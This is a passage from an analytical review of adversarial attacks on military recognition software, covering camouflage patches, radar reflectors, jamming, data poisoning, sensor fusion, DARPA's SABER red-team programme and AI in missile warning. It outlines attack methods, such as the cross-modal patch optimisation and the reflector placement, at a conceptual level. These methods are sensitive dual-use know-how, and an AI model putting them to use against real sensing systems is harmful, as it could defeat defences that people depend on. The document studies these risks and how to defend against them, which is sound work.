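Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attack would work in the physical world by driving a Jeep around a remote site with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). They attached printed colour patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran three detectors on the video, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The test favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of each detector and used patches designed to print well and tolerate changes in size.

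Adding the patches digitally to the detectors' own image sets cut detection rates almost to zero. The printed patches were far less effective. In sample frames from 100 feet (30 m), they made two of the detectors report the Jeep as two separate objects, so the software got its outline wrong but still detected something there. Above about 100 feet, the camera no longer showed the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working.

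The trial shows that attacks that work on stored images can fail outdoors, but it gives little idea of how often. RAND published sample frames from the flights but no detection rates. None of the detectors had a category for jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

The limit of 100 feet applies to that camera and those patches. A longer lens would show the same patch clearly from further away. Zhang and colleagues compare their flights with an aircraft watching from 250 km, and argue that Red might need patches the size of football fields, which only a nearly stationary target could use. That estimate depends on how sharp the aircraft's camera is. Their more general point is stronger. A detector can often recognise a vehicle from too few pixels to show a pattern painted on it, so at some distances the patch will fail while the detector still works.

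A patch that works at one size should fail at others, so the study recommends that Blue enlarge and shrink each image, run detectors suited to different sizes, and combine the results. The study does not report a test of this defence, and an attacker could respond by optimising the patch over a wider range of sizes.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that a moving vehicle would be hard to hide even with a nearly perfect patch. Suppose the patch fools the detector in 99 percent of frames. It then fails in one frame out of 100, and at 30 frames a second that means one correct detection every

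100 / 30 ≈ 3.3 seconds.

They consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle accurately.

The average is correct, but the detections would be spread out this way only if errors in different frames were independent. The researchers state this assumption in a note. The assumption is doubtful for a patch that stays in view. Neighbouring frames show the patch from almost the same angle and in almost the same light, so if it works in one frame, it will probably work in the next.

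A minute of video at this rate contains 1,800 frames, and the detector would find the vehicle in 18 of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses the vehicle throughout a given ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If they are correlated, all 18 detections could come in a single burst of 0.6 seconds, perhaps as the vehicle turned a corner, leaving it undetected for the rest of the minute.

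Clustered detections can also help the defender. A tracker that started a new track from every isolated detection would follow many false alarms, so designers often require several detections close together. If the tracker required three within ten frames, independent detections would meet that requirement only about once every 16 minutes, whereas one burst would be enough to start a track. A success rate averaged over frames is therefore a poor guide to how long a patch can hide a vehicle. The argument from video doesn't apply to a radar satellite that takes only a few images of a place before moving on.

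### Reflectors and retraining

For radar, Zhang and colleagues simulated the echo of a small corner reflector and added it to larger scenes containing MSTAR vehicles. They used a detector called RetinaNet to locate each vehicle and identify its type. The table gives RetinaNet's mean average precision (mAP).

| Test scenes | mAP (%) |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of every vehicle | 32 |
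| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of every vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

Reflectors scattered around the scene had no measurable effect, so the harm came from bright spots on the vehicles. Red could choose the centre of a vehicle without knowing anything about the network. The drop from 57 to 32 percent is therefore the effect of simple interference, and a computed arrangement might cause a larger drop. The study's usual search method got stuck when computing the best positions for three reflectors, so every possible position was tested on a few images instead. The reflectors worked best when concentrated near a single vehicle.

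Retraining restored almost all of the detector's lost performance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are probably a poor way to hide a vehicle, since Blue can train its software to detect vehicles despite them. But every vehicle shown to the retrained detector had its reflector in the same place. The published results also omit the detector's score on scenes without reflectors, so they don't show whether retraining made it perform worse on them.

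The modelled reflector may also have had the wrong brightness. The researchers simulated it for a Ku-band radar, which has a shorter wavelength than the X-band radar that recorded the MSTAR images. A given corner reflector returns a stronger echo at a shorter wavelength, and the study does not explain how they matched the simulated echo to the arbitrary brightness scale of MSTAR.

Later simulations suggest that retraining helps less when the attacker can choose where the bright spots go. In the 2022 SMGAA experiments, a classifier trained on computed scatterers still misclassified more than half the images containing three scatterers. The reflectors in SAIPAS fooled a classifier in most cases, but Lemeire and colleagues did not retrain it.

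These results don't directly contradict RAND's, because SMGAA and SAIPAS attacked classifiers, whereas RAND attacked a detector. The fall in RAND's mAP also doesn't show how many vehicles the detector missed altogether.

In a long conflict, Red would probably compute new positions for the reflectors each time Blue retrained its detector, and Blue would then retrain again. Neither RAND nor the later studies tested this cycle. The detector might become harder to fool with each round, or it might keep failing against the newest arrangement. A useful experiment would repeat the cycle several times and measure accuracy on old arrangements, new arrangements, and images without reflectors.

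Speed would matter in such a contest, which Zhang and colleagues compare with the Second World War, when each side repeatedly developed ways to defeat the other's radar and radio. They estimate that Blue would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install new software. The time to notice an attack is much less predictable, and they admit that Blue is at a disadvantage when an attack makes its software miss something. Retraining also requires correctly labeled examples. To get them, Blue would first have to find some of the hidden vehicles, whereas the researchers know where every vehicle is in a simulation.

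RAND also objects that reflectors attract attention. Bright spots in radar images are likely to be man-made, and simple image processing can find them without a neural network. Blue might then send an aircraft with an ordinary camera or ask a person to look. However, the people in RAND's scenario review only what the software detects, so Blue would need a separate alert for unexplained bright spots. This could work well in open desert but might produce too many alerts to be useful in a town or industrial area, where many structures return strong echoes.

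### Methods that also deceive people

Jamming can deceive a radar without exploiting any weakness in its recognition software. The simplest jammers transmit noise that covers part of the image. More elaborate ones use a digital radio frequency memory, which records the radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy that the radar processes as an echo. Delaying the copy by one microsecond makes a false object seem 150 m further away, because radar calculates distance as half the delay multiplied by the speed of light.

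With such a device, Red could hide real objects or create false ones anywhere in the image, and a human analyst would see the same false scene as the software. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that Red would have no reason to limit itself to subtle changes that fool only a neural network. They note that this kind of jamming requires accurate tracking of the radar, and they leave its effectiveness to a specialised study. Their report gives good reason to consider jamming a serious alternative to reflectors, but no evidence that it would be cheaper or more reliable.

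Decoys that look enough like the real object can also deceive both people and software, and large numbers of them could swamp Blue's analysts. Zhang and colleagues note that Blue could use the decoys it discovers as training examples. They did not test the decoys' effects or this countermeasure.

They rejected three other ways to hide from radar. Parking behind a larger object works only from some directions, which Red cannot control. Interference from power lines might hide a small object, but only if it is stationary and in the right place. Radar-absorbing paint is, in their view, too expensive for most objects on the ground. The attenuation patch that Zhang, Qin and Wang proposed in 2026 might also be too expensive, depending on its material and how much of the vehicle it has to cover.

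RAND's only direct comparison between computed and simpler attacks used recorded speech. A program that identifies speakers was 82 percent accurate on unaltered recordings in Mandarin Chinese. An inaudible computed change lowered its accuracy to 70 percent. Making the recording quieter lowered it to 75 percent, adding static to 56, and reducing the sampling rate to 32. Two of the three simpler methods lowered accuracy more than the computed attack did, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers had designed that attack to fool a different program, one that turns speech into text. The result therefore shows only that ordinary distortion can beat an attack built for a different task.

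Zhang and colleagues themselves were less dismissive of newer audio attacks. They cite FAKEBOB, which succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air. But they caution that many audio attacks have limited practical value, because researchers typically test them in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. They also report reproducing many but not all published attacks, and suspect that some papers present only their best examples.

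### Combining several sensors

A printed patch that fools a camera will not fool a radar or a system that intercepts radio messages, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors. When they wrote, they described adversarial attacks as limited to one type of sensor.

How much protection this gives depends on the rule for combining the answers. Suppose three sensors each miss a target 10 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time, independently of one another. With a majority vote, the system misses the target when at least two sensors miss it:

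3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

If an attack completely blinds one sensor, the other two must both find the target, and the system misses it 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of the time, almost seven times as often as without the attack.

Blue could instead accept a report from any one sensor. The miss rate under the same attack would then be 0.1² = 1 percent. But the false-alarm rate without any attack would rise from 0.7 percent under the majority vote to 14 percent. A system with few analysts might not be able to check that many false alarms.

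The sensors may also fail together. Zhang and colleagues cite an accident in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. By their reading of the official investigation, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have been wrong.

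The software also reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fusion system should keep tracking an object even when its label changes. Doing so would also help against an attack that makes a detector label the same vehicle a tank in one image and a truck in the next.

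The accident involved no attacker, and RAND did not run an experiment with combined sensors. The claim that fusion would probably defeat these attacks is therefore based on reasoning. It is most convincing when the sensors respond to different physical properties and the attacker has to change each property separately.

### One patch against two cameras

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch that hides a person from visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. It uses an insulating material that looks white to an ordinary camera and blocks body heat from a thermal one. The patch looks different in the two images, but its outline appears in both, so the researchers search for one outline that fools both detectors.

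The attack succeeds when

max(f_vis(x′_vis), f_inf(x′_inf)) < threshold,

where f_vis and f_inf are the two detectors' confidence that a person is present, and x′_vis and x′_inf are the two images with the patch. Both scores have to fall below the threshold. A simple search could easily produce a patch that works very well in one image and hardly at all in the other. To prevent this, the researchers measure progress separately for each detector,

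d = (f(x) − f(x′)) / (f(x) − threshold),

and rate each shape by the smaller of the two values. A value of 0 means no progress, and 1 means that the score has reached the threshold.

For example, suppose both detectors start with a confidence of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. Shape A lowers the visible score to 0.1 but the infrared score only to 0.8, so its values are 2 and 0.25. Shape B lowers both scores to 0.6, so both its values are 0.75. Neither shape hides the person from both detectors yet, but the search ranks B higher because its lower value is 0.75, compared with 0.25 for A. The search uses differential evolution, as AdvIB does, and needs only the detectors' confidence scores.

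The patch succeeded 73.33 percent of the time against YOLOv3 and 69.17 percent against Faster R-CNN. The researchers also report that it worked with real cameras at various angles and distances. In an extended version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), they simulated changes in viewing angle during the search, added a test on vehicles, and reported a success rate of over 80 percent. Another group acknowledges in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) that such patches can fool both visible and infrared detectors, but considers their robustness an unsolved problem.

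This work shows that one physical attack can affect more than one type of sensor, but not that fusion fails in RAND's scenario, which includes radar and intercepted communications but no thermal camera. An insulating patch light enough to wear would probably have little effect on a radar echo and none on a radio message. Visible and thermal cameras are also more like each other than like radar, because both form images in which a flat shape keeps its outline.

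Wei and colleagues also attacked two separate detectors, one for each camera. Some systems instead feed both images into a single network that learns how to combine them. Such a network might detect a disagreement between the images that separate detectors would miss. But if it had learned to rely mainly on one camera, an attacker might need to fool only that one. Results for separate detectors don't show which would happen.

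### Plans for tests on military systems

More recent official work treats the risk as unresolved. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, sponsored by the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and published on 29 September 2026, reports more worrying findings than the 2022 study. According to RAND's summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, such attacks may favour the offence and are difficult to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions. The two studies' findings do not necessarily conflict, because the 2022 study examined whether an attacker could carry out the attacks, while the 2026 study used five scenarios to explore their consequences.

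According to *SABER*, from the US defence research agency DARPA, nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown. From similar evidence, RAND infers that the practical obstacles make the risk lower than papers suggest, while DARPA infers that nobody can yet estimate the risk because realistic tests are lacking. DARPA's conclusion is safer for systems that RAND did not examine.

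SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to provide such tests. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. The team will combine physical objects, computed attacks, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare.

Bastian (2025), the programme manager, outlined two series of exercises in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail in its mission. Each series lasts nine months, with experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The first experiment sets a baseline for the red team's performance, and the targets for the next three are improvements of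 10, 20 and 40 percent over it.

The score for the red team takes account of practicality, which most academic studies leave out:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that they can be added, and the three weights θ sum to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack slows the vehicle from 10 to 6 km/h. P is then 0.6 and R is about 1.88. An attack that slows the vehicle to 3 km/h, with T and C unchanged, raises R to about 2.31. The red team could also raise R by doing the same damage more cheaply or quickly, so a higher R does not always mean a more harmful attack.

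The tests should fill several gaps in the existing evidence. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors and will receive information about the target ranging from full knowledge to almost none. The exercises will also examine how easily the defenders notice an attack. The programme does not cover improving the defences, but the red team will share its findings with the systems' operators.

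SABER will be less informative about surveillance from a distance. Bastian lists optical, thermal, lidar and radar sensors for the ground vehicle, and optical sensors with optional thermal ones for the drone. He also gives a notional example of decoys and camouflage used against an infrared recognition system. Neither series includes SAR images or missile warning. A radar that helps a vehicle avoid obstacles works at short range and has a different task from one that maps the ground from an aircraft or satellite.

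The work started later than the first announcement might suggest. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a contract worth about $3.9 million on 1 February 2026. HigherGov (2026), which tracks US government contracts, lists the contract's end date as 31 January 2028. Another contractor, Kitware, reports that it is leading the development of physical attacks. No results appear to be public yet, and some may never be, because participants in the field exercises need a security clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything.

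## What is known about AI in missile warning and what attacks would mean for it

None of the experiments described so far attacked a missile-warning system. Such a system must detect a rocket launch, estimate where the rocket is heading and alert a government in time to act. Governments publish little about the software in these systems, so outsiders have to judge the danger of an attack from the systems' general design and from research on other recognition software.

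### From hot exhaust to a warning

A ballistic missile is easiest to spot while its engine is burning. Satellites look for the hot exhaust in the short-wave infrared, as Fetter and Sankaran (2024) explain in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. A hot surface radiates most strongly at a wavelength, in micrometres, of about 2,900 divided by its temperature in kelvin. That is roughly 10 micrometres for a person at 300 kelvin and about 1.5 for exhaust at 2,000 kelvin, though the exhaust figure is only a rough guide because hot gas radiates in narrower bands than a solid surface. Sunlight also contains much short-wave infrared, so a sunlit cloud can look bright to a sensor designed to find exhaust.

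In 1970, the United States launched the first infrared missile warning satellite of its Defense Support Program. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. The program's sensors detected missile launches in Iraq in 1991, but they also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, so a hot spot alone does not prove a launch. The program's successor, the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), has sensors about 36,000 km above the equator and in elongated orbits that cover the poles.

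A newer group of satellites flies much lower. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for the US Congress, reports that the Space Development Agency plans at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, some to track missiles and others to relay data. The tracking satellites' infrared sensors should follow hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre inside the atmosphere and heat up as they fly. The agency plans to start launching the group that completes the system in 2029. A satellite in low orbit can observe a given area for only about ten minutes, so 72 are needed to match the coverage of four in the high orbit. The low satellites also move fast relative to the ground, which makes it harder to separate a target from the background.

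Each tracking satellite will process its own images. The on-board processor looks for possible missiles and records each one as a two-dimensional track, which gives its position in the image, its motion and its brightness. The satellite sends each track to the ground as a standard message. One satellite can measure the direction of a hot point but not its distance, so software on the ground combines tracks from several satellites into a three-dimensional path. If the original images stay in orbit, nobody on the ground can check a doubtful track against them.

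The Space Force is also replacing the ground system that handles warning data with FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, a 2025 Space Force article by Sodders, describes its four parts: a common computing framework, data processing, satellite control and ground stations. FORGE was already processing SBIRS data then. One official said that operators could match a detection from SBIRS with information from ground radar.

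A ground radar detects the missile itself by its echo, so it provides a check based on different physics, but it can't detect anything below the horizon. A missile at an altitude of 1,000 km comes into view about 3,400 km away, measured along the ground, if we ignore the slight bending of radar waves in the air. For a launch on another continent, radar confirmation therefore arrives minutes after the infrared detection.

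People then assess the evidence and pass it up a chain of command. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) summarises the US military's instructions for this stage, which cover the command hierarchy, procedures and measures of effectiveness. By some estimates, the wider network for controlling nuclear forces includes more than 200 separate systems (Institute for Security and Technology, *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems*, 2025). All this has to happen quickly because US leaders could have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates.

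### Where machine learning is in use

Officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States uses neural networks to detect launches. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operational use on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, describes this software as "advanced applications" developed by SciTec. Neither its announcement nor Sodders's article mentions machine learning. GAO lists the steps that the processors on the new satellites perform, but not the method they use.

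Engineers can detect a moving bright point with a neural network or with hand-designed filters, and they don't have to disclose their choice in a press release, so its omission doesn't show which method they used. The choice matters to an attacker because gradient attacks exploit what a model has learned from examples. Hand-designed filters also have weaknesses, but their designers can usually analyse them.

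The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that AI assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors. It also wanted the decision to use nuclear weapons to remain with people. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, examines and criticises the proposal for AI assistance.

Other accounts describe the use of AI in broader terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that AI is being applied to some components of the US nuclear command network, which includes early warning, decision-making and the deployment of forces. That wording does not specify whether those components include launch detection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control &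 Communications* (2025) states that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, a claim that must include software much older than today's neural networks.

SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the systems into which China has integrated AI, which they use for decision-making and situational awareness. This is the most direct public claim about current use, but it does not show that a neural network identifies launches. There is less public evidence on Russia. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, expect the United States, Russia and China all to explore nuclear uses of AI as they compete for advantage.

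### Attacks on models aboard satellites

Shigol, Peled and colleagues presented *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* at SpaceSec, a workshop on satellite security, in February 2026. The study scores the risk of adversarial attacks on five satellite uses of machine learning, none of which is missile warning. The table gives the scores for attacks on integrity, which make a model produce wrong results. Higher scores mean more risk.

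| Use of machine learning | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding radio jamming | 6.97 |
| Steering radio beams | 9.03 |
| Allocating radio frequencies | 8.93 |
| Detecting interference in radio traffic | 8.34 |
| Detecting faults in a satellite from its own measurements | 7.23 |

The most persistent threat was poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train or retrain a model. Missile warning could be vulnerable to it because real launches are rare, so developers may have to train on simulated examples or data from outside suppliers. An attacker would need access to that data but not to the satellite.

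The scores come from a risk model, not from attacks on satellites. The method, called FRAME, combines attack success rates from published research with answers to a questionnaire that a language model helps to conduct. Shigol and colleagues then weight the feasibility of an attack by the system's orbit, its operator and the part attacked. Systems in low orbit get 1.0 and those in geostationary orbit get 0.7, because low-orbit satellites use more commercial parts and are replaced sooner. Government systems get 0.2, compared with 0.8 for private and research systems. Ground software gets 0.7, and a satellite's payload, such as its sensors, gets 0.4.

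The researchers chose these weights by judgement. When they varied the weights, poisoning and similar attacks still ranked highest, which shows that the ranking is stable but not that the scores match real risks. The study's abstract also describes anti-jamming and fault detection as especially vulnerable, although they have the two lowest scores in the table.

The new missile-tracking satellites fly in low orbit and rely on commercial designs, which may make them easier to attack, but they belong to a government with strong defences. Together, these factors suggest that the ground software deserves at least as much attention as the models in orbit.

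Shigol and colleagues recommend that satellites fall back on fixed rules when a model behaves abnormally, and that operators compare results computed in orbit with results computed on the ground. For a tracking satellite, operators would have to download at least some of the original images to make this comparison, which takes time and bandwidth.

An attacker also has simpler options. Military Times' *Space warfare in 2026* (2026) lists jamming, cyberattacks and dazzling a sensor with directed energy among the threats to US military satellites, and cites officials who report such reversible attacks daily or almost daily. A dazzled sensor can't detect a launch whatever software it uses, but its operators would probably notice that it had stopped working. After a successful adversarial attack, the system could still appear to work normally.

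### How far the published attacks carry over

Studies of pedestrians and MSTAR vehicles provide only indirect evidence about missile warning. They show that neural networks trained on radar and infrared images can fail when someone chooses the input carefully. A network trained to detect launches would probably share this weakness to some degree, but the studies don't show how large a change an attacker would need to fool it, or whether anyone could make that change in practice.

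The infrared trials with real cameras depended on covering part of a warm body. A patch can't be attached to a rocket's exhaust, which is a stream of gas, and from orbit the exhaust may fill only a few pixels, like the targets in small-target detection. Dimming the exhaust would help to hide a missile, but, like ordinary thermal camouflage, it would work against any kind of software.

An attacker would also have trouble testing the attack. Most published methods of finding an attack require a copy of the model or hundreds of queries to it, and outsiders can get neither from a warning system. A state could fire a missile and watch for a reaction, but the reaction would reveal little about how the software had scored the launch.

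MSTAR studies are more relevant to the search for mobile missile launchers, because both involve military vehicles in radar images. But a classifier that identifies a vehicle already centred in the image performs only the last step of that search.

### Finding mobile launchers

Surveillance of launchers takes place before any missile flies. A mobile launcher survives by moving and hiding, so a country that could track all of a rival's launchers might hope to destroy them in a first strike. Fetter and Sankaran argue that ordinary cameras can't track them all, because daylight and clear skies coincide only about 30 percent of the time over land. They checked the weather at four US submarine and bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

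Persistent tracking would therefore depend on radar. SAR provides detailed images of parked vehicles. A related technique, ground moving target indication, detects moving vehicles by the shift in frequency of their echoes. The satellite's own motion causes a far larger shift, which makes the technique difficult to use from orbit.

Cost used to rule out such a system. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office estimate that designing and building 21 radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion. Those satellites could have imaged a given area at 1 m resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, though each covers roughly a hundredth of the area. Hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. 45eNord.ca's *Les projets du Pentagone visant à suivre les avions depuis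 l'orbite* (2026) reports that the United States is working on tracking ground vehicles from orbit and has a $4.16 billion agreement with SpaceX for satellites that track aircraft.

So many images would overwhelm human analysts, and the software would face a severe problem of numbers. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a program which mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 percent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, since

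1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100.

This calculation does not involve an attacker. Owners of launchers can make the task much harder with old-fashioned disguise. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary lorry from outside. Better image recognition could not have distinguished it from hundreds of thousands of similar vehicles, because there was no visible difference.

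Missile-recognition software can also fail when conditions change. A US Air Force program was trained to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. A commander who trusted the higher figure might order a strike expecting it to destroy nearly every launcher.

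### What each mistake would cost

Launch warning and launcher surveillance involve very different risks, even if both use similar software.

| Task | Missed target | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a launch | Leaders lose time to protect people, disperse forces or intercept the missile | Leaders may retaliate against an attack that never happened |
| Surveillance of launchers | A launcher survives and can still be used | Analysts or weapons go to the wrong vehicle, or normal movements look like preparations for war |

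A state planning a surprise attack would want its rival's warning system to miss the launch. It would have little reason to create a false alarm of a nuclear attack, since the rival might retaliate against its cities. But repeated minor alarms could help it if they led operators to distrust the system. A third party might also create a false alarm to provoke a war between two rivals.

In surveillance, both kinds of mistake help the owner of the launchers. Missed launchers survive, and decoys mistaken for launchers use up the searcher's time and weapons.

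### Whether adversarial weakness raises nuclear risk

Tamburrini argues that using AI in a warning system can leave leaders with less time to decide. His argument starts with ordinary errors. Developers have few real launches to learn from, and a statistical classifier will sometimes be wrong however well they train it. Because one mistake could start a nuclear war, people have to check its answers. Checking takes time, and the main attraction of automation was to give leaders more time. If software saves two minutes of processing but people need three minutes to verify the result, leaders have one minute less than before.

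Tamburrini argues that neural networks also make this checking harder. They rely on patterns that may mean nothing to a person, so an operator can't easily find out why the system reported a launch. People also tend to trust a machine over a colleague who disagrees with it (automation bias). Adversarial examples add mistakes that no person would make, and an enemy could cause them on purpose. He thinks nobody can simply patch this weakness, because it comes from the way these networks learn.

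His argument about time is convincing and doesn't depend on an attacker, but his argument about deliberate attacks is weaker. In his examples, software classified a toy turtle as a rifle and, under altered lighting, a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Both involve visible objects close to a camera, and he claims only that similar failures in early warning can't be excluded. That possibility is a good reason to test a system before relying on it, but it doesn't show that an attack is likely.

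The danger would also depend on whether the system lets the software cancel alerts or only add them. The 2021 commission suggested that AI could help eliminate false detections, but if the software can cancel an alert, an attacker who fools it can hide a launch. Software that can only add alerts to those from existing methods can still be fooled into raising false alarms, but it can't suppress a real warning. A government could therefore limit what an attack might achieve without making the neural network more robust.

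Fetter and Sankaran think new sensing technology could make crises safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Large groups of small satellites would make warning systems harder to destroy, which should reassure a government that it will still be able to detect an attack during a crisis. But persistent surveillance could threaten mobile launchers, bombers and submarines in port. Even partial tracking could be dangerous if a country saw its rival preparing to disperse its forces and felt pressure to strike before they dispersed.

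Vulnerability to adversarial attacks could then be stabilising, because a disarming strike is less likely to succeed if it relies on software that is easy to fool. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that technologically mature and determined states can currently offset such threats to their nuclear forces. They add that a country seldom shows all its countermeasures in peacetime, so its rival can't be confident that tracking software would work in war.

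Their argument relies partly on evidence that attacks transfer well between networks and need little information about the target. Results from radar images are less clear, since the scatterers computed in the SMGAA experiments transferred poorly. But a country hiding launchers has many other tools, such as decoys and disguise, so their conclusion doesn't depend on adversarial examples alone.

A more serious difficulty is that the weakness deters a first strike only if the potential attacker knows about it, so unreliable surveillance is most dangerous when it appears reliable. The Air Force program that was right a quarter of the time but reported being right 90 percent of the time would have led its users to think it was reliable.

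### What an independent sensor adds

A warning system that waits for a second type of sensor can filter out most false alarms. Suppose a satellite sees 10,000 harmless heat events a year, such as fires and reflections, and mistakes 0.1 percent of them for launches. It then raises

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a year.

Now suppose a radar also checks each event, has the same error rate and makes its mistakes independently. Both sensors would be wrong about the same event only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. But if the radar errs in 10 percent of the cases where the satellite errs, both would be wrong 10 × 0.1 = 1 time a year. False alarms would then be a hundred times more frequent, even if the radar's overall error rate were the same. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator needs to know how often two sensors fail together.

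Independent errors between the two sensors would also limit an attack. If an enemy made the satellite software report all 10,000 harmless events as launches, an unaffected radar would still reject all but about ten. This is a strong argument against the idea that fooling one neural network could start a war. Requiring both sensors to agree offers less protection against a missed launch, because an attacker could block the warning by fooling either one.

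Errors can coincide for several reasons. A harmless space launch produces real exhaust and a real radar echo, so both sensors would correctly detect a rocket and neither would reveal its purpose. Satellites that run the same trained model share its weaknesses, so hundreds of them do not provide hundreds of independent checks. The Space Development Agency buys satellites from several contractors, which might help if their software differs. The research on combining sensors has not tested any of these situations in a warning system.

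Sensors may also send their results through a shared network. Fetter and Sankaran recount reports that Israel hacked Syrian air defences before bombing a reactor in 2007 and disrupted the link between the radars and their operators' screens. An intruder in such a network could affect every sensor at once without fooling any recognition software.

Human judgement adds a different kind of check, because an officer can consider whether anyone has a reason to launch a nuclear attack now, which the sensors can't detect. This check matters even when the two sensors rarely make the same mistake. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack in a given year is one in 1,000, and both sensors give a false alarm together once every 100 years on average. About ten out of eleven joint alarms would then be false.

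### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Serpukhov-15 command centre outside Moscow when the warning system reported five intercontinental missiles from the United States. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, describes how the screen flashed "launch" and a siren sounded. Petrov judged that the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack.

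According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he doubted the alarm because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles and because he knew the system was new and little tested. His superiors later reprimanded him for not following protocol. Investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight on clouds, which the satellite sensors had mistaken for missile exhaust.

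The incident shows that an infrared warning system can mistake a natural event for a launch several times in a row. If the five reported missiles all came from the same sunlight and the same sensors, they were closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Nobody had tried to deceive the system, so the incident is not evidence about adversarial attacks.

The Petrov case is encouraging but limited evidence for human review. It concerns one officer on one night, and a colleague with the same information might have followed the rules. Petrov doubted the warning partly because the system was new and showed only five missiles, and those circumstances may not recur. Operators would have less reason to distrust a system with a long record of accurate warnings, and anyone who staged a false attack could make it look much larger.
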